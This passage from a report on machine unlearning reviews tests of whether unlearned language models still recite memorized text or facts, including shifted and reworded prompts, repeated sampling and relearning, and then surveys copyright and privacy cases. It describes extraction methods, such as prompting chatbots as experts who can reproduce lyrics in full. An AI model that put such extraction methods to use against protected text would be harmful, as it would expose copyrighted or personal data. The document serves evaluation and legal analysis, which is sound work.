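The reference score also differs between collections, so no single cutoff works for all of them. On MUSE News, the reference model had never seen the articles but scored 20.8, so it would fail a rule that required scores below 20. The same rule would pass the Who's Harry Potter model on Books, even though that model answers questions about the novels well.

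### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal drawn from this evidence, not an established protocol. It runs the same prompts on the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference model, and it varies four things:

- **Offset:** the prefix starts 0, 64, 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens into the training sequence.
- **Prefix length:** the prefix has 50, 500 or 2,000 tokens.
- **Exposure frequency:** the passages appeared 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in training.
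- **Prompt form:** the tester gives the prefix alone, after unrelated text that returns it to its training position, after the sequence's true opening and some filler, or in a chat request.

With 100 passages at each frequency, the test would use 400 passages with up to 60 prompts each, or up to 24,000 prompts per model and 72,000 for all three. Xu and colleagues needed about three minutes to generate and score 500 continuations with their 8B model on a machine with four GPUs. At that speed, the whole test would take about seven hours, or 29 GPU-hours, though long prompts would add to this. Training the 8B model took about 3,060 GPU-hours, so training the reference model would take far more compute than running the prompts.

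Changing the offset or the prefix length also changes which part of the passage the test covers, so the main comparison should be between the three models on the same prompt rather than between different prompts on the same model.

| Original model | Unlearned model | Reference model | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites | Doesn't recite | Doesn't recite | Unlearning blocked recall from this prompt |
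| Recites | Recites | Doesn't recite | The text is still in the model |
| Recites | Recites | Recites | The result doesn't count as a failure, since the retain set is enough |
| Doesn't recite | Doesn't recite | Doesn't recite | The prompt can't show whether recall changed |

For each prompt, the tester would record the probability of the true suffix, the probability of near-copies and the number of bits per token. Bits per token are especially useful in the last row of the table, where no model recites the text. If the text takes 1.8 bits per token under the unlearned model and 4 under the reference model, the forget set has left a clear trace. If it takes far more bits under the unlearned model than under the reference model, unlearning has gone too far and left a different kind of trace.

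The developers who perform the unlearning shouldn't know which starting points and prompt forms the testers will use. Otherwise the developers could train the model on those prompts too, and the test would again measure suppression in a familiar context. The testers could publish the ranges in advance and draw the exact prompts at random after receiving the model.

Outside testers usually can't control how often a model saw a text in training or find the true offsets. They could still scan each book from many starting points, as Cooper and colleagues did, and sort passages by how well the original model recalls them. Without a retrained reference model, they would need carefully matched unseen texts, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

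Some of the necessary models may already exist. *Train Once, Answer All* also added MUSE News articles to the training data of its OLMo models, with 1, 10 or 100 copies of each article. It kept some articles whole and split others into seven paragraphs, either at the same points in every copy or at new random points in each copy. The paper doesn't report results from this part of the experiment, but the researchers have released the models and data.

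Comparing the fixed and random splits would show whether varied starting points make a text easier to recite from the middle. Someone could then run unlearning methods on the released models and see which versions of the articles are hardest to remove. The standard OLMo-2-1B could stand in for the reference model, as long as its web data doesn't contain the same articles.

### What zero recalls can rule out

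Suppose that a tester picks n passages at random from the forget set, prompts the unlearned model once for each and gets no recitations. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share r of all the passages would produce a recitation, the chance of missing them all is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

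The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Passages tested, none recited | Upper bound on the recall rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The Books forget set in MUSE divides into about 8,600 pieces of 128 tokens. If a model recites none of 100 tested pieces, the upper bound on the share it can recite is 3%, which still allows for about 250 pieces, or 32,000 tokens of the novels. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 pieces and finding no recitation.

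The bound only covers the kind of prompt the tester used. A thousand failures with prefixes from offset 128 provide very little evidence about prefixes from offset 0. The bound also depends on whether near-copies count as recitations.

The same formula applies to repeated sampling from one prompt. If 1,000 samples contain no recitation, the probability of recitation per sample is probably below 0.3%, but that bound is still above the usual 0.1% threshold for extraction. A tester who has the weights can calculate the probability directly instead of sampling.

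A random sample of passages from a forget set is enough to support a claim about that set, even if they all come from the same book, but it may not support a claim that the method works on books in general. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes the MUSE Books forget set as four Harry Potter novels. Passages from these novels share an author, characters and a training history, so if unlearning works on one passage, it will probably work on many of the others. A thousand passages from these novels therefore provide much less evidence about books in general than the same number of passages, each from a different book.

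Statisticians estimate this loss with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of passages per book and ρ is the correlation between results from the same book. With 250 passages from each of four books and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 passages give about as much information as 39 independent ones. Zero recalls would then give an upper bound of about 7.5% instead of 0.3%. If every passage in a book always gave the same result, the test would have only four independent trials, and the bound would rise to 53%.

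A tester can't estimate the correlation from a test with no recalls, because every result is the same. The tester could estimate it from the original model, which does recite some passages, although unlearning might change it. Using more books helps whatever the correlation is. With a correlation of 0.1, testing 25 passages from each of 40 books would lower the bound to about 1% with the same 1,000 prompts.

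## Harder tests of models that passed as unlearned

A test covers only the kind of prompt it uses, so researchers have retested unlearned models with different prompts, more attempts and a little extra training. Most of them asked the models for facts. Huang and colleagues tested for exact text, so their results are the most relevant to verbatim recall.

### Shifting and rewording the prompt

Huang and colleagues took passages that GPT-Neo 125M could reproduce verbatim and split each into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. They tried three ways of making the model forget the continuation: gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning (which changes only a small subset of weights) and neuron pruning (which switches off selected neurons). They then gave the unlearned models about 1,000 variations of each prompt.

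Some variations kept the original start of the prompt and added up to 20 tokens of the true continuation, while others cut up to 29 tokens from the front. A third kind replaced a word with a similar one, using about ten substitutes per word from ChatGPT. The table shows the average number of tokens that matched the memorized text. For the variations, it counts only the best result for each passage.

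| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the models recited in full rose from 22% to 56%. The models therefore recited in full about 44% of the passages they had seemed to forget.

The comparison favours the new prompts, because it compares one attempt using the original prompt with the best of about 1,000 attempts using new ones. Some shifted prompts also contained part of the answer. These advantages could explain a few extra matching tokens, but a model is unlikely to guess 50 tokens in a row unless the text is boilerplate.

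Neuron pruning held up best, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text when given the altered prompts, so its low scores may partly reflect damage to the model. Huang and colleagues mostly rely on earlier studies to assess how these methods affect general ability. Those studies found that the methods raise perplexity on other texts.

Cutting the start of a prompt usually makes recall harder for an ordinary model. In these unlearned models, some of the shifted prompts produced better recall than the original. We would expect this if unlearning had mainly suppressed the continuation after one particular prompt.

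This still doesn't test the offset effect, because the shifts were small and the researchers didn't measure where each prompt had been in its training sequence. No study discussed here varies offset systematically on unlearned models, so it is unknown whether unlearning a book from the openings of its training sequences also removes what a model can recite from 500 or 2,000 tokens further in.

### Asking for the same fact in another form

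The results of factual recall tests also depend on the prompt. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to remove facts about famous people from a Llama 3 model, then tested it for those facts in three formats. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, as a percentage.

| Model | Question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
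| Before unlearning | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 |

Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about a person with a refusal such as "I don't know". Direct preference optimization trains it to prefer such refusals to its original answers. Both methods worked best on questions, the format used in training. Rejection tuning cut the probability of the right answer by 58% for questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank prompts and 6% for multiple choice.

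Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO, a more stable variant) used ordinary prose about each person as training text instead. The forgetting carried over well to fill-in-the-blank questions but less well to multiple choice. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods suppress particular tokens. Training may make "1947" less likely after a question about Stephen King's birth, but it doesn't make the letter A less likely, and A is the right answer if 1947 is the first option.

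Multiple choice also lets a model guess. If each question had four options, a model with no knowledge would average about 25%, and gradient ascent would have removed about 31% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with the 20% drop in raw probability. The gap between formats is smaller on this measure but remains.

The prompts were simple questions an ordinary user might ask, with no search for unusual wording and no access to the weights. But no model had been trained without any text about these people, so the experiment can't show what score complete removal would have produced.

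Ye and colleagues propose editing the weights so that the model treats one concept as another, for example reading "Stephen King" as "Donald Trump". They report that this works across formats much better than the standard methods. But it changes how the model interprets a name, so the facts about King may still be in the model. A good further test would identify him without naming him.

Changing the wording of the forget set seems to matter less than changing the question. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that unlearning on masked, rewritten or watermarked text gave results that overlapped by more than 93% with those from the original text. The proposed explanation is that a few important tokens survived each change, and that training on those tokens alone worked about as well. This fits the idea that unlearning acts on particular tokens, but it doesn't show that the forgetting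 carries over to a new question format.

### Connections between facts

A rewording that helps recall under one unlearning method may hurt it under another. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied questions about Harry Potter and about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two unlearning methods. One was a version of Who's Harry Potter that trains the model to give generic continuations, and the other was gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs.

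They wanted to know whether facts with many connections to other facts are harder to forget. For Harry Potter, they built a network of 1,296 characters, places and other entities, linking those that appeared in the same chapters. They then scored each prompt x by the entities it names:

score(x) = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

Here freq(n) is the number of times entity n appears in the prompt, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest central character. An entity that appears once and is two links away adds 0.72 to the prompt's score. Prompts with more entities, or more central ones, score higher.

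Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts produced more correct answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with Who's Harry Potter, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent, they were negative for every combination of model and subject, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

Shah and colleagues tested whether the score itself affected recall by rewriting prompts to name more or fewer connected entities without changing the question. For example, they might replace "the legislation" with the name of the bill. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after each rewrite, as described in the paper's text.

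| Change to the prompt | Who's Harry Potter | Gradient ascent with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Lower score | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the Who's Harry Potter method leaves the connections between facts intact, so a prompt with more connections can still reach the answer. They say gradient ascent damages weights that many connected facts share, so the same prompt makes the model rely on the most damaged weights.

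Parts of the evidence don't fit this account. Under gradient ascent, the high-scoring prompts started with more correct answers than the low-scoring ones (0.37 compared with 0.13), although the negative correlation predicts the opposite. The labels in the paper's table also contradict its text. Prompts that claimed authority, such as "As a Hogwarts records official", had the highest average scores, so they should have reduced recall after gradient ascent. Instead, they raised it by 5 to 17 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and subject.

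Naming a bill or a character also makes a question clearer, which could help a model whose knowledge is intact. This simpler explanation could account for the rise under Who's Harry Potter, but not the fall under gradient ascent. The safest conclusion is that no single rewording is the hardest test for every method, so testers need several.

### Sampling many answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues kept the prompt the same but drew 200 answers to each question, then estimated the score of the best answer among k of them. If c of n answers reveal the fact, the chance that a random group of k includes at least one of them is

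1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If only 2 of the 200 answers reveal the fact, the chance is 1% for one answer and 87% for 128.

They applied this to TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The table shows the estimated percentage of questions for which at least one answer revealed the fact, as judged by another language model.

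| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues take the rising scores as evidence that the models have not forgotten. But the retrained reference model, which had never seen the facts, still reached 62.2% after 128 samples. A model can guess many TOFU answers, such as an author's genre, and the judge may also accept answers that are only roughly right.

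Compared with the reference, gradient difference and NPO clearly left some knowledge behind. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The scores for BLUR-NPO and LoUK, two other unlearning methods, don't show this, since both stayed below the reference even with 128 samples. LoUK's score still depended heavily on the number of samples, rising from far below the reference with one sample to just below it with 128.

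RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. Its score of 4.1% is a success if the aim is to keep the model from ever giving the answer, but it is too low if the aim is to match a model that never saw the data. A model that suggests every plausible profession for someone except the true one could help a user work out what was removed.

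The sampling settings had a large effect on how much leaked. When top-p sampling kept only the tokens in the top 20% of the probability, drawing more samples revealed little, even at a high temperature. A company could limit leaks by fixing these settings on its servers, but anyone with the weights could change them.

On the news articles in MUSE, the average score of NPO's best answer rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128. The true answers are often only a few words long, so lucky guesses are a problem here too. In both benchmarks, the samples are answers to questions, so they don't show how often an unlearned model would recite a whole passage.

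### Popular and rare facts

How a model learned something may also affect how well it can be made to forget it. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 questions ranked by how many people view the Wikipedia page about each question's subject. They fine-tuned models on all the answers, then tried to remove either the most popular 10% or the least popular 10%.

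The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Scores are the average overlap with the true answer, from 0 to 1. "Other facts" are the 80% not targeted for removal in either experiment.

| Method | Popular facts removed | Other facts | Rare facts removed | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
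| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| RMU | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Borisiuk and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that popular facts are harder to remove. Gradient difference and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal states for the forget set, removed less of the popular facts than of the rare ones. Gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts, but also lowered scores on other facts more. For NPO, the two drops grew roughly in proportion. The score on the target facts fell 3.7 times as much as the score on other facts when the targets were popular, and 3.9 times as much when they were rare.

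In a larger experiment that removed 15% of the facts, gentle gradient ascent cut the score on popular facts from 1.00 to 0.50 and left other facts at 0.84. The same setting barely affected rare facts, leaving them at 0.94. Doubling the learning rate (the size of each weight update) erased nearly everything the model had learned from the benchmark, whichever group it targeted. On Gemma 7B, however, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all lowered scores much less on popular facts than on rare ones, which supports the researchers' conclusion. RMU lowered both scores by similar amounts.

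Much of the damage did not show up on general benchmarks. After gradient ascent on the popular facts, Llama's score on other facts fell from 0.99 to 0.41, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%.

The comparison also confounds popularity with how the model learned the facts. On the 15% sets, the original 8B model scored 0.54 on the popular facts before fine-tuning but only 0.05 on the rare ones, so it learned nearly all the rare facts during fine-tuning, just before the researchers tried to remove them.

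*Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026), a second study by the same team, reports that this difference affects unlearning. According to its abstract, which also appears under the title *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, fine-tuning a model on the forget set before unlearning made forgetting smoother and improved retention of other knowledge by 10–50%. TOFU and MUSE also add their forget sets through fine-tuning, so their results may overstate how well unlearning works on text that a model learned in its original training.

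### How the training text presents a fact

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on the same facts about invented people, presenting each fact in either one wording or three, then applied gradient ascent or task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

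They measured how much knowledge of other facts the model kept as it lost the target facts. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate, and higher scores are better.

Unlearning was harder when the target facts had appeared in three wordings and the other facts in one. It was easier when only the other facts, or all the facts, had appeared in three. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording helps a model organize its knowledge, which makes individual facts easier to separate. But a fact with three wordings also appeared in three training texts instead of one, so the results for one group of facts may partly reflect how often the model saw them.

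Scores depended heavily on how the facts were arranged in the training texts. Most scores were close to 0.5 when facts to forget and facts to keep appeared in the same paragraphs, but they were generally around 0.6 or higher when each text contained a single fact. Removing whole paragraphs worked better than removing individual facts from them, and giving each fact its own sentence also helped.

Removing a whole novel is more like removing whole paragraphs, whereas removing one person's details from a news article means separating them from the surrounding text. These experiments covered only fine-tuned models and facts, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to verbatim passages from original training.

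### Planting data in known weights

All these tests measure unlearning by the model's output. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether unlearning changed the weights where the information was originally stored. Nobody knows exactly which weights these are in an ordinary model, so the researchers chose them in advance.

They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights, leaving out the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change them all. Three groups made up the forget set, and the other three made up the retain set.

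The researchers then applied three existing unlearning methods and scored how strongly each one changed every weight. They measured precision as the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. This measure would be 0.5 for random changes and 1 for perfect targeting.

For email addresses in the 1B model, the best of the three methods, SimNPO, reached only 0.515, even though it had done well on the usual output tests. A fourth method, OracleGrad, was given the locations of the weights that held the forget set and could change only those. It scored higher, at 0.915, as expected.

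Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the unlearned information could be recovered. They lightly trained each unlearned model on details of other people, then prompted it 200 times about each of 100 people in the forget set. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex reproduced large parts of the forget set. SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. Email addresses are partly guessable from names, but OracleGrad's low rate suggests that guessing explains little of the leakage from the weaker methods.

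The pattern varied by type of data. SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted recovery equally well for numbers such as those on driver's licences, and the 7B model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex. Precise targeting therefore wasn't always necessary to resist recovery in this test.

OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from the other three methods, so its advantage may not come entirely from knowing the right weights. The planted data is unusual too, because it is stored in weights scattered at random through the model. A method could in principle make information unusable by changing other weights that the model needs to retrieve it. Low precision is therefore a reason to test for recovery, but it doesn't prove by itself that unlearning has failed.

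### Objections to the harder tests

Developers can fairly object that a model that recovers information after more training may only have learned it again. If the new training text contains the forgotten passage, the test is weak evidence of what the model had kept.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tests unlearned models by giving them extra training on data that doesn't overlap with the content being tested. The models tended to recover the forgotten content anyway. As a control, the retrained reference model should get the same extra training. If only the unlearned model recovers the content, at least a trace of it was still in that model's weights.

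A correct answer can also come from somewhere other than the forget set. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that comparison models retrained without a particular article lost the facts found only there, but kept facts that other sources stated or implied. This matters less for long verbatim passages, which a model can rarely reproduce from other sources unless those sources quote them.

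Some developers may be claiming only that ordinary users won't see the text, not that it has been removed from the model. Recovering the text by retraining the model doesn't refute that claim. But Ye and colleagues used ordinary question formats, and a popular service may answer the same question far more than 128 times. Testing even this narrower claim therefore requires varied prompts and many samples.

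Suppression may be enough to meet that claim if the developer keeps the weights private, and it can also do less harm to the model. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that act only while the model is running preserve its general abilities but may leave the underlying information intact. This protection may not last once the developer releases the weights and others can retrain the model.

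## Court rulings and regulators' opinions on copyright and privacy

The law also helps determine whether a developer must remove a text from a model or only stop the model from producing it. If the weights count as a copy of a book, an output filter leaves an infringing copy in place, but if only outputs can infringe, a good filter may be enough to comply with copyright law. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions a week apart on whether weights count as copies, although they applied different laws to different evidence.

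| Case | Evidence of recall | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Lyrics of nine songs, given in reply to simple requests | Storage and output: both infringe |
| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | No output claim left by the time of the judgment | Storage: the model is not a copy |
| Kadrey v Meta, California, June 2025 | About 50 words at most from any plaintiff's book | Training: fair use on the evidence presented |
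| The New York Times v OpenAI, New York, filed December 2023 | 100 articles that GPT-4 continued from their openings | Training and output: main claims allowed to proceed in April 2025 |
| Like Company v Google, EU Court of Justice | One summary of a news article | Mainly output: adviser's opinion in November 2026, judgment to come |

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects licence fees for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and custom agents based on GPT-4o for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus and the first and second verses. They turned off web search in the agents and told the agents they were experts who could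 reproduce any song's lyrics correctly and in full.

The chatbot returned altered versions of the lyrics. The court held that comparing the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt could establish memorization. It treated both the lyrics memorized in the model's weights and the lyrics in the output as reproductions, and GEMA didn't have to identify a separate block of data inside the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop both kinds of reproduction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It accepted that responsibility for an output could pass to a user who provokes it, but did not think that simple requests amounted to provocation.

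This is fairly strong evidence of recall. The opening requests contained a title but none of the lyrics, so the model couldn't have copied them from the prompt. Telling a model that it is an expert may make it more willing to answer, but doesn't supply the lyrics. The result is a poor guide to recall of novels, though, because many websites reproduce popular lyrics, and a song is so short that even its last verse is close to the opening.

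The court's statement of facts also includes the broader claim that researchers can use perplexity and entropy to determine whether an output was memorized without access to the training data. This claim is too strong for short or formulaic text, which a model may predict well without having been trained on it.

GEMA argued that the model itself is deterministic, because the same input always gives the same probabilities, and that any randomness comes from the software that then picks the tokens. Probabilistic extraction also relies on the probabilities being fixed for a given input.

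Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### One match in 176 attempts

The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026 in a case about Suno, a music generator. According to Conventus Law, the evidence concerned the music of six songs, not their lyrics. GEMA prompted Suno with the lyrics, the title and a style, and repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the matches. The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the input, the weights and the probabilities stay the same. It accepted one matching output per song as proof of memorization.

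The court was right that repetition leaves the probability per attempt unchanged, but it does raise the chance of at least one match, including an accidental one. If a model that had never been trained on a song produced something similar once in 1,000 attempts, 176 attempts would give a 16% chance of a match. The true rate for a whole melody is probably much lower, but running equally many attempts on songs that the model can't have memorized would test this. The court refused to appoint an expert, noting that Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation.

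The number of attempts did matter to one of GEMA's claims. Under German law, "making available" a work means letting people access it at a time they choose. The court rejected that claim because a user might need 176 attempts, but it still found that Suno had communicated the songs to the public in another way.

The court compared the weights to an image file with scattered information and to an MP3, which discards detail. It didn't require each song to be stored as an exact copy or at a fixed location. This fits the evidence that language models spread memorized passages across many weights. The order in LG München I (2026) also covers reproduction for training in the United States. The judgment was open to appeal.

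### Images in London

Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* notes that by the trial Getty had accepted that there was no evidence that the model was trained in the UK, and had abandoned its copyright claims about training and outputs. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK or dealt in there.

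The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a reproduction of the work. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, she found that Stable Diffusion didn't store or reproduce Getty's works. Copying the images while making the model wasn't enough to make the model an infringing copy. Mills & Reeve point out that, on this reasoning, a model's output can be nearly identical to a training image even though the weights don't store the image.

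In Munich, the lyrics the model produced were the evidence of what it contained, whereas Getty's argument in London rested on how the model had been made. The London court didn't have to explain how a model could recite a particular long text without storing it, so its ruling is weak authority on a language model that can produce most of a novel. According to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

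### Whether recitable text is a copy

Lawyers disagree about whether the Munich court was right to infer from a model's output that the model stores the work. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the position of Cooper and Grimmelmann, who treat memorization as a property of the model. In their view, a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy by querying the model, whatever the user intended. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, reports that most German and international scholars regard memorization as reproduction. A minority, including Leistner and Antoine, disagree, arguing that nobody can identify a specific work within the weights.

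Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that GEMA's evidence consisted only of what ChatGPT could be induced to output and assumptions about what this reveals about the weights. The objection has force for short or predictable text, but much less when a model without web access produces a long, distinctive passage that a comparable model, trained without the passage, can't produce. The information must then be in the weights, since the prompt doesn't contain it.

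Experiments can't settle whether the law should count information in this form as a copy. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating latent statistical representations as fixed copies. It also argues that the ruling undermines the EU's text and data mining exception, which lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out.

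American courts may take a more practical approach. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that they will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. The two call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley previously represented defendants in several AI cases, including Meta in the Kadrey case.)

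If weights count as a copy of a text only when extracting it is straightforward, their legal status would depend on the available prompts. The weights might count as a copy of a novel's opening chapter but not of chapter 20, and suppressing a passage could mean that they no longer legally contain a copy, even though they still hold the information. It is also unclear for whom extraction must be straightforward. A researcher with the weights can use methods that a chatbot's users can't, and a new method can make a passage easy to extract years after the developer released the model.

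### How the choice of prompts can mislead a court

In Kadrey v Meta, thirteen authors sued over the use of pirated books to train Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria found that even prompts designed to make Llama recite its training data had produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books. He ruled that the training was fair use, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence that it harmed the market for their work. He stressed that the ruling applied only to these authors and did not make such training lawful in general. He did not have to decide whether the weights contained a copy of the books.

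The 50-word figure depends on the prompts and models tested. Cooper and colleagues could extract almost nothing from *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey. But when prompted with a single sentence, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 10,000 words of an essay in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. The Munich court distinguished Suno's case from Kadrey v Meta because the training material in the American case had not reappeared in outputs. Later tests weaken that distinction, at least for some of the plaintiffs.

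The New York Times's main exhibit against OpenAI is a set of 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the beginning of an article, continued with long, nearly verbatim passages. The exhibit contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often such prompts failed. OpenAI responded that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had put parts of the articles into its prompts. Both sides could be right. Long matches are strong evidence that the model had memorized those articles, but 100 successes in 20,000 attempts, for example, would be a success rate of only 0.5%. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead without deciding whether OpenAI had infringed.

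A court could overestimate or underestimate how much of a book a model has memorized, depending on where in the book the test prompts start. If a publisher prompts a model with the first page of a novel and gets the next three pages, that is good evidence about those three pages, but it could greatly overstate recall of the other 300. The developer might respond with 1,000 prompts from the middle of the book, none of which triggers recall. But in the planted-book experiments, moving the prefix by only 128 tokens could stop the model from reproducing text it had memorized, so the developer's test could just as easily understate what the weights contain.

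To measure how much of a book a model has memorized, an expert should test prefixes of several lengths from throughout the book and disclose every attempt. A long recitation from one starting point is still evidence of memorization if attempts from other points fail, but those failures help show how much the model can recite and how easily.

A long prefix can be a good test of whether a model has stored a text but a poor test of harm from its outputs. Someone who can paste 500 tokens from chapter 20 into a chatbot already has that part of the book, so a successful continuation is weak evidence of what ordinary users receive. Claims about output need prompts much closer to normal use, such as a request for a song by its title.

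### Retrieved articles and the EU Court of Justice

A chatbot can also reproduce text that its model never memorized. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, which involved an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini for a summary in Hungarian, naming the website and the subject. The answer included the dimensions of a special pool and criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

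Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* argues from the dates that the model was very unlikely to have been trained on this article and had almost certainly retrieved it from the live website. Unlearning would not prevent such an answer, because the text comes from the web each time. Anyone testing a chatbot for recall therefore needs to know whether it can search. GEMA's lawyers turned search off for their tests.

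On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the EU court not to answer the questions about training (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He considers them hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works, but he reserves the right to refine his views on the hypothetical questions.

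That is more favourable to developers than the first Munich ruling. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the German court applied the exception to creating training material but not to training the model itself. If the EU judges follow Szpunar's advice, they will decide the case without resolving that disagreement.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the Advocate General's opinion, gives two factors for deciding whether a chatbot's output infringes a publisher's reproduction right. The first is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The second is whether its answer only reports facts or reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Answers would generally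 have to reuse the expression systematically to infringe the separate right of making available. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test for infringement.

Tests of verbatim recall only partly measure this. Szpunar doesn't regard paraphrasing as a complete defence, so an answer with a low ROUGE-L score could still infringe. Conversely, an answer could repeat a factual sentence word for word without replacing the article. A test for systematic reuse would need many realistic questions about many articles, because a single example can't show how often reuse happens.

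Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against it. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Whether a model stores its training data also matters under privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. A developer therefore has no personal data to erase from an anonymous model, but keeping or running a model that is not anonymous can count as processing personal data.

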